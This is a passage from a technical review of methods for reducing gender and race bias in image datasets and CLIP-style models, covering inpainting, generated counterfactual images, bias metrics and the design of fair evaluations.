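| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 48.2 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 / 10,102 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 41.0 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 34.6 |

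Balancing made gender somewhat harder to guess from the COCO model's predictions, but it hardly changed the imSitu result and did not reduce amplification on either dataset. It also removed 73% of the COCO pictures and lowered precision by 10 points. The size of the amplification is a little uncertain because the second classifier received the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no true labels, which carry less information. This problem affects the balanced and original data alike, so it does not explain why balancing failed to reduce amplification.

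Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled cues cause the bias. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures but are not labelled. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then predict "cooking" too often for women. Children are then a proxy, like the concepts that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to balance with M4, except that nobody has listed children as one.

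Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, state the problem formally. A dataset has no spurious correlation between a group *g* and an attribute *a* if

$$
p(a\mid g)=p(a).
$$

Rebalancing can make this true for each labelled attribute, but doesn't guarantee it for combinations of attributes or for unlabelled attributes, such as the colours in a picture or a person's distance from an object.

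Combinations of objects can reveal gender even when every label is balanced. In a set of 200 photographs, for example, 50 men might appear with both a dog and a pizza and 50 with neither, while 50 women appear with only a dog and 50 with only a pizza. Half of each gender appears with a dog and half with a pizza, so an audit of single labels would find no bias. Yet a model that checks for both objects can identify the gender every time. Real datasets are less extreme, but COCO has 51 objects that often appear with people, and no one could balance all their combinations by removing pictures.

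### Repainting the person

Hirota and colleagues keep the scene in each picture and replace the person. They mask the largest person, and a second person if that one is also large. An inpainting model, which fills in a blank area to fit a written description, then paints a new person there. The description is the original caption with the gender word changed where necessary, so one photograph of "a man with a dog" produces both a synthetic man and a synthetic woman with that dog. Everything outside the mask, labeled or not, then appears equally often with each gender.

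Inside the mask, the generator decides, and it may dress women in brighter clothes or leave out the tool a man was holding. Hirota and colleagues therefore generate 30 versions for each gender and rank them in three ways:

- CLIP scores how well the picture matches the description.
- An object detector lists the objects in the new picture and the original, and the score is higher when the lists agree.
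- A program shrinks both pictures to 14 by 14 pixels, which removes the detail, and compares their colours.

They add the three ranks and keep the version with the best total. With 28,487 COCO training pictures and two genders, there are about 1.7 million candidates.

The filters help a lot but leave many differences. Crowd workers compared the selected versions of 300 pictures with the originals and judged the clothing and nearby objects similar in 57% of cases, up from 9% for versions chosen at random, and the colours similar in 46%, up from 7%. If the remaining changes differ systematically between synthetic men and synthetic women, they are new proxies for gender, even if every scene has equal numbers of men and women.

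### Leakage and ratio on COCO

Hirota and colleagues tested the edited pictures by training object classifiers on them and evaluating the classifiers on real photographs. One of their two measures of bias was leakage. Their version gives more weight to confident guesses than Wang and colleagues' does, and it subtracts the leakage of the true labels without corrupting those labels first. A score of zero means the classifier's predictions reveal no more about gender than the true labels do.

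To calculate the ratio, the researchers hid the people in the test pictures and had the model guess gender from what was left. They then divided the larger count of guesses by the smaller, so the best possible score is 1. If the model guesses "man" 630 times and "woman" 100 times, the ratio is 6.3. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, a standard image network.

| Training data | Mean average precision | Ratio | Leakage |
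|---|---|---|---|
| Original COCO pictures | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Pictures removed to balance labels | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Pictures repeated to balance labels | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Original pictures plus inpainted ones of the other gender | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Inpainted pictures only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Training only on inpainted pictures cut leakage by 44% and lowered precision by 0.4 points. Removing pictures lowered precision by 8.1 points and barely reduced leakage, which Hirota and colleagues attribute to the loss of variety. Inpainting had a smaller advantage over reweighting, which gives more weight to under-represented examples. Reweighting reduced leakage to 8.3 but raised the ratio to 9.1.

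The fall in the ratio from 6.3 to 1.1 is less reliable evidence than the leakage result that the link between gender and objects weakened. COCO has more than twice as many pictures of men as of women, so guessing "man" is usually right when the person isn't visible. The inpainted set has equal numbers, which removes this advantage even if the model still relies on stereotyped surroundings. A model that guessed "woman" for every kitchen and "man" for every sports field could also score 1 if the test set had as many kitchens as sports fields.

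Other tests also support a real effect, though its size varies. On OpenImages, a second photograph collection, leakage for the same network fell from 18.9 to 14.6, about half the relative reduction on COCO. Leakage for perceived skin tone on COCO fell from 3.2 to 2.3. The ratio of BLIP-2 captions mentioning one gender to those mentioning the other fell from 5.7 to 1.2, and a leakage score for the model's captions fell from 4.7 to 2.5.

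None of these experiments tests a shared embedding space. The object classifiers started from weights trained on ImageNet and predicted labels from a fixed list, while the captioning models generated sentences. A classifier can stop using the presence of a man to predict "tie" without any change in where CLIP places the word "engineer". One of the captioning models, ClipCap, builds on CLIP's image embeddings, but Hirota and colleagues scored its captions, not those embeddings.

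### Why mixing real and synthetic pictures can backfire

Hirota and colleagues tested keeping the real photographs and adding synthetic ones only where a group was missing, which an editor would usually prefer. This kept slightly more precision than replacing the real photographs but removed less bias. They think it removed less bias because the models learned to recognise inpainting.

About 70% of the real pictures in COCO show men. Each real picture gets an inpainted version showing a person of the other gender, so about 70% of the inpainted pictures show women. The mixed set has equal numbers of men and women in every scene, but a model can use a blurred face or an odd texture as a sign that the person is a woman.

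To check, Hirota and colleagues inpainted a random body part, such as a hand, in each test picture without changing the person's gender. A ResNet-50 trained on the mixed set predicted 3.7 men for every woman on the original pictures and 1.5 on the inpainted ones. For Swin-T, another network, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6, so inpainting a hand or head was enough to make "woman" the more common prediction. The ratio hardly changed for models trained only on inpainted pictures (1.9 to 1.8 for ResNet-50), because inpainting traces appeared equally with both genders in their training data.

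This evidence is convincing, and it matters most for rare categories. In the earlier example, an occupation had five pictures of a group and 995 of everyone else. If an editor generated the missing 990, nearly all of that group's pictures would be synthetic and all the others real, which would give a model a very easy cue for identifying the group.

One remedy is to edit every picture, including those in which the person's gender stays the same. Another is to train on synthetic and real pictures in separate stages. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, train a classifier on a balanced synthetic set and then retrain only its last layer on the real, biased photographs. Most of the network never trains on the biased data, so it has less opportunity to relearn the bias. CLIP has no final layer of fixed categories,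 so a CLIP-style model would probably need a different version of this method.

### Three attempts with CLIP

Three projects have trained CLIP itself on edited or generated images of people. *SocialCounterfactuals* generates sets of near-identical pictures that differ in two traits, such as race and gender. *They're All Doctors* (Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generates pictures of people at work and also changes the training loss. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) edits only the visible skin of people in real photographs. The table shows what each project used to measure bias and what happened to accuracy on ImageNet.

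| Project | Pictures | Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SocialCounterfactuals* (race and gender) | 95,232 generated, with a fifth of the occupations held back for testing | One pass, starting from a released CLIP | 59.3% to 55.4% |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | About 200,000 generated, half of them showing professions | Up to 30 passes, starting from a released CLIP | 68% to 61% |
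| Sirotkin and colleagues | Subsets of 606,041 photographs and their 1.2 million edited versions | 30 passes, starting from a CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 70.2% to between 63.3% and 70.1%, depending on the subset |

All three measured bias only after fine-tuning a model already trained on biased web data. They therefore show whether edited pictures can correct an existing model, but not what would happen if a model were trained without the unedited ones from the start.

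### Sets that differ in race and gender

Captions in *SocialCounterfactuals* follow a template, as in "a photo of an Asian female doctor". For each occupation, Stable Diffusion generates images of all 12 combinations of six races and two genders together, sharing part of its internal calculation between them to keep the pose and background similar. Other sets combine gender or race with physical descriptions such as "old" or "tattooed". The researchers generated 5.4 million images and kept 170,832 after filtering.

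"Debiasing Image Datasets to Debias Shared Vision-Language Embeddings" used MaxSkew to measure bias on occupations that were not in the fine-tuning data. A search for "a construction worker" returned 12 pictures, and the score compared the most common group's share with one twelfth. Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average score from 1.02 to 0.77 for race and gender, and from 1.19 to 0.87 for race and physical characteristics. Two other models, ALIP and FLAVA, also improved on every type of set. The effect on new occupations is encouraging because an editor could never generate pictures of every job.

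But 1.02 isn't a sign of strong bias. A search that returned 12 pictures at random from 12 equally large groups would also average about 1.02, since it would almost never return exactly one from each. The pictures within a set are nearly the same, so a model that ignored race and gender would tend to return whole sets together and score well below the random level. CLIP's fall to 0.77 after fine-tuning is a move in that direction.

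The researchers also tested the race-gender model on real photographs. MaxSkew fell by about 19% (from 0.269 to 0.219) on VisoGender, which shows people at work, and by about 12% (from 0.323 to 0.283) on PATA. These modest reductions show that what CLIP learned applies beyond the synthetic pictures.

The experiment has no control in which CLIP trains for the same time on generated pictures with the usual stereotypes, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of synthetic portraits, whether or not they are balanced. Narrow training is also a likely reason for the 3.9-point loss on ImageNet. Image search on Flickr30K declined less, with the right picture coming first 67.3% of the time, down from 69.4%.

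### Generated doctors and a changed loss

Abdel Magid and colleagues used a language model to write about 8,300 captions for roughly 270 professions, such as "a chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup", and removed any words for gender or race. An image generator produced three base pictures for each caption. A second program then masked the hair, face, arms and legs, and an inpainting model filled in the masked areas four times to show people of different ages, genders, nationalities and body types. The clothes, tools and background stayed the same.

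The neutral captions are an advantage over those in *SocialCounterfactuals*. Seshadri and colleagues' analysis of Stable Diffusion suggested that pictures captioned "female engineer" may do little to change what a model associates with "engineer" alone. The captions here give only the occupation, such as "architect" or "nurse", which is also what people usually type into a search box.

Fine-tuning used the ordinary CLIP loss plus a second term:

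$$
L=\beta_1 L_{\text{CLIP}}+\beta_0 L_{\text{cf}}.
$$

The term *L*_cf compares pictures only with each other. It pulls together the embeddings of pictures made from the same base picture and pushes them away from the rest of the batch. Pictures of two people in the same kitchen with the same pan should then have similar embeddings, whatever the people's gender or skin colour. The two β values set the weight of each term.

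The researchers then blended the old and new models by averaging their weights:

$$
\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.
$$

The main results use α = 0.5. The table gives MaxSkew for the original CLIP and the blended model at two image patch sizes.

| Test | Patch 16, before | Patch 16, after | Patch 32, before | Patch 32, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
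| FairFace, race | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| PATA, gender | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| PATA, race | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

A gender score of 0.26 means that about 65% of the results show one gender, and 0.13 means about 57%. The improvement is large on FairFace, which contains cropped faces with almost no surroundings. It is smaller on PATA, where people appear in scenes, and one model's gender score there did not change. This is a little disappointing because the method was designed to separate people from their surroundings.

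The data seem to matter more than the extra loss. On PATA, fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone gave a MaxSkew for race of 0.41, and adding the extra loss at equal weight gave 0.39. Increasing the number of profession pictures from 25,000 to 100,000 had a clearer effect, lowering the larger model's gender score on FairFace from 0.17 to 0.13. This is useful evidence for editing data, since most of the improvement for race on PATA came from pictures that anyone could add to an ordinary training run. The evidence would be stronger with a control set of the same size and style but with stereotyped people.

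Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 7 points in one model and 8 in the other, while performance on Flickr image search stayed within a point of the original. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe performance on other tasks as similar to the original's, which is fair for Flickr but not for ImageNet. A smaller α reduces the loss, and accuracy rose slightly for α up to about 0.2, but a smaller α also reduces bias less.

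Differences in training data may explain why these results seem to conflict with Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' finding that brief fine-tuning is a poor way to remove occupational stereotypes. M4's balanced web data contain relatively few pictures of any given job, whereas every profession picture in this set bears directly on the link between a job and a person's appearance. Such concentrated training probably works faster, but it probably also made the model worse at recognising everything else.

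### Edits confined to skin

Sirotkin and colleagues argue that repainting a whole person gives the generator too much freedom. They mask only visible skin, such as faces and hands, and leave hair and clothing unchanged. They prompt the inpainting model with "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman", leaving out occupations, which might trigger stereotypes. They also edit the captions, changing "actress" to "actor" and "king" to "queen", but keep neutral words such as "artist". This avoids mismatches such as an image edited to show a woman but still captioned "businessman".

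They applied the method to Conceptual Captions, one of the two datasets in which Ross and colleagues had found bias. Of the 2.13 million pictures they could still download, 606,041 contained people, and they turned each of these into one picture of a man and one of a woman. The method has obvious faults. It gives everyone in a group photograph the same gender, sometimes distorts the faces of people lying down, and occasionally adds a camera. It also alters recognisable people without their consent, a problem Hirota and colleagues avoided by painting over the whole person.

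For the bias tests, Sirotkin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten mixtures of real and edited pictures. One measure, person preference, is how often the model matches a picture to "a photo of a person" more closely than to "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". A higher score for men means the model treats men as the default kind of person. Another measure is how often the model identifies each gender correctly. The table gives results for the original model and five of the mixtures.

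| Fine-tuning pictures | ImageNet | Person preference, men / women | Gender identified, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 0.73 / 0.05 | 98.6% / 98.4% |
| Real men and real women | 70.0% | 0.39 / 0.09 | 98.9% / 97.4% |
| Real men, and the same pictures edited into women | 69.2% | 0.99 / 0.98 | 96.9% / 96.8% |
| Real women, and the same pictures edited into men | 69.1% | 1.00 / 0.85 | 81.1% / 100% |
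| Edited pictures only, with every gender switched | 67.7% | 0.98 / 0.73 | 29.5% / 98.3% |
| All real and edited pictures | 63.3% | 0.03 / 0.07 | 97.1% / 91.2% |

After fine-tuning on real pictures of men and the same pictures edited into women, the model was almost equally likely to call a man or a woman "a person", and its ImageNet score fell by only 1 point. Fine-tuning on real pictures of both men and women did not have this effect. However, the result with edited women was the best from ten mixtures, and the reverse mixture left a larger gap between men and women and made the model misidentify nearly a fifth of men.

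The claim that the method reduces the gap in identifying gender is weak. The original model had a gap of only 0.2 points, and just one of the ten mixtures produced a smaller one. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that CLIP relies on clothing to tell men from women, so it misidentifies edited men in women's clothes. That would explain the result for the mixture with every gender switched. However, accuracy on men also fell to 88% when the men were edited versions of other men, wearing men's clothes, and all the women were real. The model may have learned to associate traces of editing with men, as in Hirota and colleagues' mixed set. This doesn't explain every result either, because the model trained on real men and edited women identified 99.6% of real women correctly.

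The occupation results are also hard to interpret. The original model recognised some jobs, including nurse and dancer, more than 7 points better for one gender than the other. Fine-tuning on the pictures with every gender switched nearly closed the gaps for nurses, doctors and patients. But the fine-tuned model identified fewer than a third of men as men, so it may treat male and female nurses alike partly because it has trouble telling men from women. Fine-tuning on all the pictures combined improved recognition of nurses and dancers but did not narrow the gap between men and women.

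Sirotkin and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to Ross and colleagues' proposal. They trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions after replacing none, half or all of the pictures of people with edited pairs. They evaluated these models only on ImageNet, where accuracy rose slightly. That gain may be due to dataset size, because replacing each photograph with two made the fully edited dataset about 28% larger. The experiment shows that editing people at this scale need not harm general recognition, at least for a small dataset. An association test on the same models would have shown whether the edits reduced bias.

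### What generators can and cannot supply

Image generators are trained on the same kind of skewed web data as CLIP, and sometimes on the same datasets. A dataset generated from prompts that don't state a gender, like those Seshadri and colleagues used, would therefore reproduce the skew it was meant to correct.

Naming a group in the prompt usually corrects its share of the generated images. Of 1,200 images sampled from *SocialCounterfactuals* before the last stage of filtering, 90.8% showed the right occupation, gender and race. Stable Diffusion failed to produce a woman in 12% of the prompts for Middle Eastern women, compared with 1% to 5% for women of other groups, and never failed to produce a Middle Eastern man. In a separate sample, it failed to produce male midwives or maids of any race, but it could produce female police officers. The generator therefore often fails on the combinations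 that most need extra images.

Basu and colleagues found the same weakness in pictures of birds. Stable Diffusion often puts a waterbird on water even when the prompt asks for one on land. More specific prompts such as "a flamingo on pavement" can help, but whoever writes them needs to know which species and settings are suitable.

A set of images can also have the right number of people from each group but contain stereotypes in the rest of the picture. For "football player", Stable Diffusion showed American football for White, Black and Latino people and soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. Each picture fits its caption, but the set links race to a sport. When the researchers tried varying religion, the pictures mostly represented religious differences through race, so the researchers dropped them.

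Generated people may look more typical of their group than real people do. Sirotkin and colleagues tested how often CLIP correctly identified gender in three kinds of picture. It did so for 78% of men and 93% of women in real photographs from Conceptual Captions, 92% and 97% in their own edited pictures, and more than 99% of both in *SocialCounterfactuals*. Filtering contributes to this difference, because the *SocialCounterfactuals* researchers kept a race-gender set only if CLIP could identify the intended gender in all 12 pictures. This excludes people whose gender is ambiguous to CLIP, so a model fine-tuned on the dataset is trained on few such people.

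The same project lost 87% of its race-gender sets and 99% of its sets for race and physical characteristics at the first filter. One poor picture was enough to discard a set, so these figures overstate how often the generator failed. If pictures passed or failed independently, a failure rate of about one picture in seven would produce losses on that scale, for sets of 12 and of 30 alike. But the filter did reduce coverage, leaving 158 of the original 260 occupations.

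Geng, Hsieh and colleagues make a more basic objection in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. Every synthetic picture derives from the data that trained the generator, so a developer could search that data for relevant real pictures and train on those instead. In their image classification experiments, the real pictures worked better. Retrieval would also avoid the artefacts that caused problems in Hirota and colleagues' mixed set. If LAION contains a few hundred usable photographs of a group, a developer should probably look for them before generating any.

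An image generator can sometimes supply pictures of a group when there are none to retrieve. Basu and colleagues tested this with datasets in which 99.9% of the training pictures fitted a stereotype, such as women being blonde and men not. Because the data contained almost no blond men, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of blonde women and then prompted it for blond men. Classifiers trained on the balanced sets beat a standard method that concentrates training on the worst-performing group, and their advantage grew as the bias became more severe.

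The generator succeeded because blond men were rare only in that dataset. Stable Diffusion had learned about men and blond hair from a far larger collection and could combine them. Groups that are also rare in the larger collection are a harder problem. *SynthFaces* (2026), a large balanced dataset of generated people, improved parity between groups in tasks such as face recognition. The paper notes that combinations uncommon in its face generator's training data may look less realistic or vary less. An editor could request and get a thousand pictures of women from Nagaland, but the count would not reveal whether they were all slight variations on a few faces or on the generator's generic image of an Indian woman.

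Generators therefore look most useful for supplying missing combinations of familiar things, such as a male midwife or a woman repairing a car, if someone checks the output. They are much less reliable for groups they have learned little about, and those groups still need real photographs.

### Training from scratch on synthetic people

None of the CLIP experiments trained a model from scratch on demographically balanced synthetic images and then measured its social bias. One reason is the computing power needed to generate the images. Hirota and colleagues needed 72 hours on six graphics cards to generate theirs. If they spent all of that time on the COCO training images, the same cards would take about 30 years to process the 107.5 million LAION-400M images in which Girrbach and colleagues found people. A large company could do it in weeks with several thousand cards.

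Training on generated pictures is feasible at a moderate scale. *SynthCLIP* (Hammoud, Itani and colleagues, 2024) trained CLIP models entirely on generated captions and images, and released a dataset of 30 million pairs. At that scale, the researchers report performance comparable to that of models trained on real data. They wanted to remove the need for real pictures rather than balance the people in them, so the result provides little evidence about bias. A fully synthetic dataset would at least give every group the same artefacts, if the editor generated all the groups in the same way.

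SynthFairCLIP aims to do the missing experiment. It combines real image-text pairs from DataComp and CommonPool with pictures from diffusion models, and balances demographic groups across professions, activities and settings. It appears to be the same project as EuroHPC JU's *FairCLIP*, which received 32,000 node hours on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona between July 2024 and July 2025 for training runs on small, medium and large datasets. The project says its releases include trained models, data and tools for measuring bias, but it does not appear to have published any bias results by early December 2026. Its results will be hard to interpret unless each demographic group has a similar share of synthetic pictures.

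## How to test whether a dataset edit has debiased an embedding

The CLIP experiments with edited and generated images lacked the controls needed to show how much of the change came from balancing the people in them. A better test would train CLIP-style models from random weights on several versions of one dataset, then compare them on measures chosen beforehand.

### Targets and comparison runs

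Researchers should set the target shares, word lists, test images and main measure before they see any results. The same search results can look fair against one target and skewed against another. If researchers test ten edits that do nothing, using the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to work.

The test needs at least three training sets: the original data, the edited data and a random cut of the same size as the edited data. In the earlier example, the editor reduced 1,000 photographs to 600, with equal numbers of men and women and 15 engineers of each gender. A random cut to 600 controls for the lost data, but it would keep about 93 engineers, while the edited set has 30. A model trained on the edited set might therefore link engineers less with men only because it had learned less about engineers. A matched cut, with 30 engineers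 in the original ratio of men to women, controls for this difference.

| Training set | Men / women | Male / female engineers | What a comparison with the edited set measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 / 300 | 140 / 15 | The whole effect of the edit, including lost data |
| Random cut | 420 / 180 | 84 / 9 | The effect of choosing which images to drop |
| Matched cut | 420 / 180 | 27 / 3 | The effect of balancing men and women |
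| Edited | 300 / 300 | 15 / 15 | |

In web data, the matched subset should also contain as many pictures of people as the edited set. If the edit adds generated pictures, the control should add the same number from the same generator, in the original gender proportions.

Every model should process the same number of image-text pairs, even if that means repeating a smaller dataset. Otherwise the model with less data also trains for less time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that association bias grew with longer training on the original data, so a shorter run could look like successful debiasing.

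Each training set also needs runs with several random seeds, which determine choices such as the starting weights. Suppose the gap between men and women varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two training sets is then about 4.5 points with three seeds per set and about 1.9 points with ten. Three seeds would therefore be enough to detect a large effect but probably not a modest one.

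### What to measure

Representation bias and association bias can respond differently to the same edit, so the test should measure both. For association bias, the editor should leave some occupations out of the balancing and test on those. If bias falls only for the balanced occupations, the edit has probably changed what the model learned about those jobs without weakening its general link between gender and work. The test should also cover attributes that the editor did not balance, since an edit that reduces gender bias could increase age or race bias.

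A model might also score well because it can no longer tell men from women. Researchers should check this both on people who fit gender stereotypes and on people who don't. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) found in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that CLIP frequently misgendered people with unstereotypical hairstyles, such as long-haired people who use he/him pronouns.

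Another test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the embeddings. Zhao and colleagues trained one on CLIP's embeddings of FairFace portraits, and it was right 94.7% of the time. After they applied SFID, an earlier post-hoc method that overwrites 100 of the embedding's 512 numbers, a new probe was still right 94.0% of the time. Yet SFID lowered the same CLIP model's gender skew in searches of Flickr30K photographs from 0.172 to 0.074. A high probe score therefore doesn't mean a data edit has failed, because searches can become more balanced while gender remains easy to predict from the embeddings.

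Quality tests should include both tasks that involve people and tasks that don't. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' rebalancing improved results on ImageNet but worsened them on COCO retrieval, and averaging the two could have hidden both changes.

The last step is to test the model in a practical use. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested post-hoc methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They requested 100 pictures for each of 34 occupations without stating a gender. Without debiasing, the more common gender made up about 84% of an occupation's pictures on average, by their measure. Their method reduced this to about 78%.

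They also tested prompts that stated a gender, and checked by hand the pictures for the five prompts that a CLIP score rated worst. The generator followed the stated gender in 75.4% of these pictures before debiasing and 74.6% after. With an older method, the gender balance on neutral prompts was almost the same, but the generator followed the stated gender only 53.4% of the time. Testing only neutral prompts would have missed this difference.

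A dataset edit is harder to test by generating images with Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion was trained on embeddings from one particular text encoder, and a newly trained CLIP model has a different embedding space, so the researchers would have to retrain the generator as well. An easier test is to run image searches with queries that people really type and count who appears on the first page of results.

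### How test images and word lists can mislead

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) showed in *Balancing the Picture* that ordinary photographs can make even a system that ignores gender look biased. They replaced the gendered words in COCO captions with neutral ones, then ranked the captions with TF-IDF, a formula that counts words shared with the query and gives rare words more weight. It cannot directly favour men or women. The table gives MaxSkew for the top 25 results.

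| Ranking method | All test images | Equal numbers of men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Random ranking gets a bias score above zero by chance. TF-IDF scores about as high as CLIP because men and women appear in different scenes. In COCO, men are over-represented in sports pictures, and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. A search for a person on a skateboard will therefore return mostly men, regardless of how the search method treats gender. Equalizing the total numbers of men and women doesn't fix this, because the scenes still differ.

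A CLIP score of 0.28 on these images is therefore weak evidence of the model's own bias. A data edit that leaves the score at 0.28 might still have worked, because the remaining skew could come from the test set. Researchers can check for this by running a gender-blind method on the same images and reporting its score beside the model's.

Researchers can also edit the test images. Smith and colleagues made a male and a female version of each of 3,973 COCO photographs, keeping the background the same. Five CLIP-style models had bias scores between 0.23 and 0.29 on the original photographs and between 0.22 and 0.24 on the edited ones. Smith and colleagues infer that much of the reported bias comes from backgrounds.

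That is a reasonable explanation for the differences between models, but a score of 0.23 still means a split of about 63 to 37. A model that responded only to backgrounds would tend to return both versions of a scene together and score close to zero, so some of the remaining skew probably comes from the people, or from traces of the editing.

Averaging can hide bias as well. Smith and colleagues also tried Bias@K, which is positive when a search returns more men than women and negative when it returns fewer. On the balanced COCO images, CLIP's average Bias@K over all searches was close to zero because searches that favored men cancelled out searches that favored women.

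Word lists cause similar problems, and the result can depend on which encoder researchers test. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran association tests on CLIP's image and text embeddings separately. The image embeddings linked men with careers. On the test of gender and science, the text embeddings showed a large, significant effect against the stereotype, while the image embeddings showed no significant effect. Someone who reported only one of these results could conclude that CLIP follows stereotypes, goes against them or does neither. Girrbach and colleagues' fit also changed with the probe images. A good test would use several word lists and image sets and report each result.

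An edit can seem more effective than it is if the test images resemble the edited data. Zhao and colleagues identified the 100 embedding coordinates that best predicted gender in FairFace's cropped faces and the 100 that best predicted it in FACET's photographs of people in scenes. Only 40 coordinates were on both lists, compared with about 20 expected by chance. A correction that works on cropped faces may therefore miss much of what identifies gender in other images. Smith and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that had been debiased on FairFace, and its skew on COCO was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for ordinary CLIP. The two models had different patch sizes, so this comparison is only suggestive. For the same reason, a dataset of generated people needs a test on real photographs.

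### How many test images a rare category needs

Suppose a model recognises the occupation in a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ pictures of one group and *p*₂ of *n*₂ pictures of another. The 95% margin on the difference is about

$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.
$$

With 40 pictures per group and recognition rates near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between groups is about 22 percentage points. If the model recognises 60% of the male beekeepers and 40% of the female ones, the true gap could be from roughly zero to 40 points. With 1,000 pictures per group, the margin is about 4 points.

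Testing the original and edited models on the same pictures helps, because only pictures they disagree on affect the change in the gap. The last column of the table assumes that they disagree on 10% of pictures.

| Test images per group | Margin on a gap | Margin on the change in a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 46 points | 29 points |
| 40 | 22 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 3 points |

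The figures for nine images are rough because the formula works poorly for such small samples. None of the margins include variation between training seeds, and using more test images would not reduce that variation.

Nine images is a realistic group size, since Xiang and colleagues' dataset, FHIBE, has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. The images are also not independent, because the main participants appear in about six each. Forty images might show only seven people. If the model makes the same mistake on every image of a person, the margin of error is closer to that for seven images than for forty.

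Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. With 52 occupations and a 5% threshold, two or three would show a significant gap by chance. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups that models handled best and worst, they included only groups with at least ten people and made the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grew.

When each occupation has few pictures, pooling occupations is often the only practical solution. Forty pictures per group in each of 25 occupations make 1,000 per group, enough to measure an average gap fairly well. But the average can't show which occupations improved, and gaps in opposite directions may cancel out. Researchers should decide before the test whether they are making a claim about one occupation or about occupations in general.

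### What the main test sets can measure

| Test set | Contents | Group labels | Main use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 faces | Perceived race, gender and age | Whether a face alone changes a word's similarity | No scenes or occupations |
| FACET | About 32,000 images of 50,000 people | Perceived gender presentation, age and skin tone | Recognition gaps in 52 occupations and activities | Few pictures of many combinations |
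| MIAP | About 100,000 images of 454,000 people | Perceived gender presentation and age | Associations in everyday scenes | No race or skin tone |
| FHIBE | 10,318 images of 1,981 people | Self-reported pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone | Gaps between detailed groups, and their causes | No occupation labels |

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) draws its faces from a large collection of Flickr photographs and aims for a balanced racial mix. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), crowd workers labeled the faces, a model trained on those labels checked them, and the dataset's creators reviewed the disagreements. The faces are cropped, so backgrounds have little influence, and if an embedding places "engineer" closer to the men than to the women, their real jobs are unlikely to be the reason. But a model that had stopped linking women with kitchens might show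 no improvement on FairFace, because the pictures contain no kitchens.

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) can measure errors that matter to users. Its images show people in varied scenes, labelled by trained annotators from six countries. A small CLIP model recognised dancers 21.7 points more often and nurses 12.9 points more often when they looked female, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they looked male. Some of these gaps may come from other differences between the pictures, such as the tools or settings shown with male and female gardeners. The dataset also includes only 95 people whom annotators placed outside the gender binary, fewer than two per category on average.

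MIAP has far more people and ordinary backgrounds, but Gustafson and colleagues note that its labels for what the pictures show are incomplete. A picture without a "nurse" label may still contain a nurse, so MIAP is better for comparing a model's average outputs than for measuring the model's errors.

FHIBE differs most from the others because its participants gave informed consent, described themselves and received payment. About 45% of its images come from Africa, compared with about 3% for FACET and 2% for MIAP. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test CLIP and found that it chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people with he/him pronouns but only 38% of those with she/her pronouns. FHIBE is therefore useful for testing whether a model treats men as the default.

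But FHIBE is not a balanced sample of the world. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that it has too few older people and too few people with lighter skin. Participants also had to pass an English test. They tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which may be why many models do better on FHIBE than on web photographs.

Two test sets can give opposite results. Xiang and colleagues found that person detectors were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. They traced much of the disagreement to pose and how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the accuracy gap between skin tones was no longer significant in pictures where most of the body was visible. A model trained on an edited dataset should therefore improve on more than one test set before anyone claims a general reduction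 in bias.

FACET's terms forbid training on its annotations, while FHIBE's terms allow training only for methods that detect or mitigate bias. A researcher who trains on FHIBE should then test on a different dataset.

### Post-hoc debiasing as the baseline to beat

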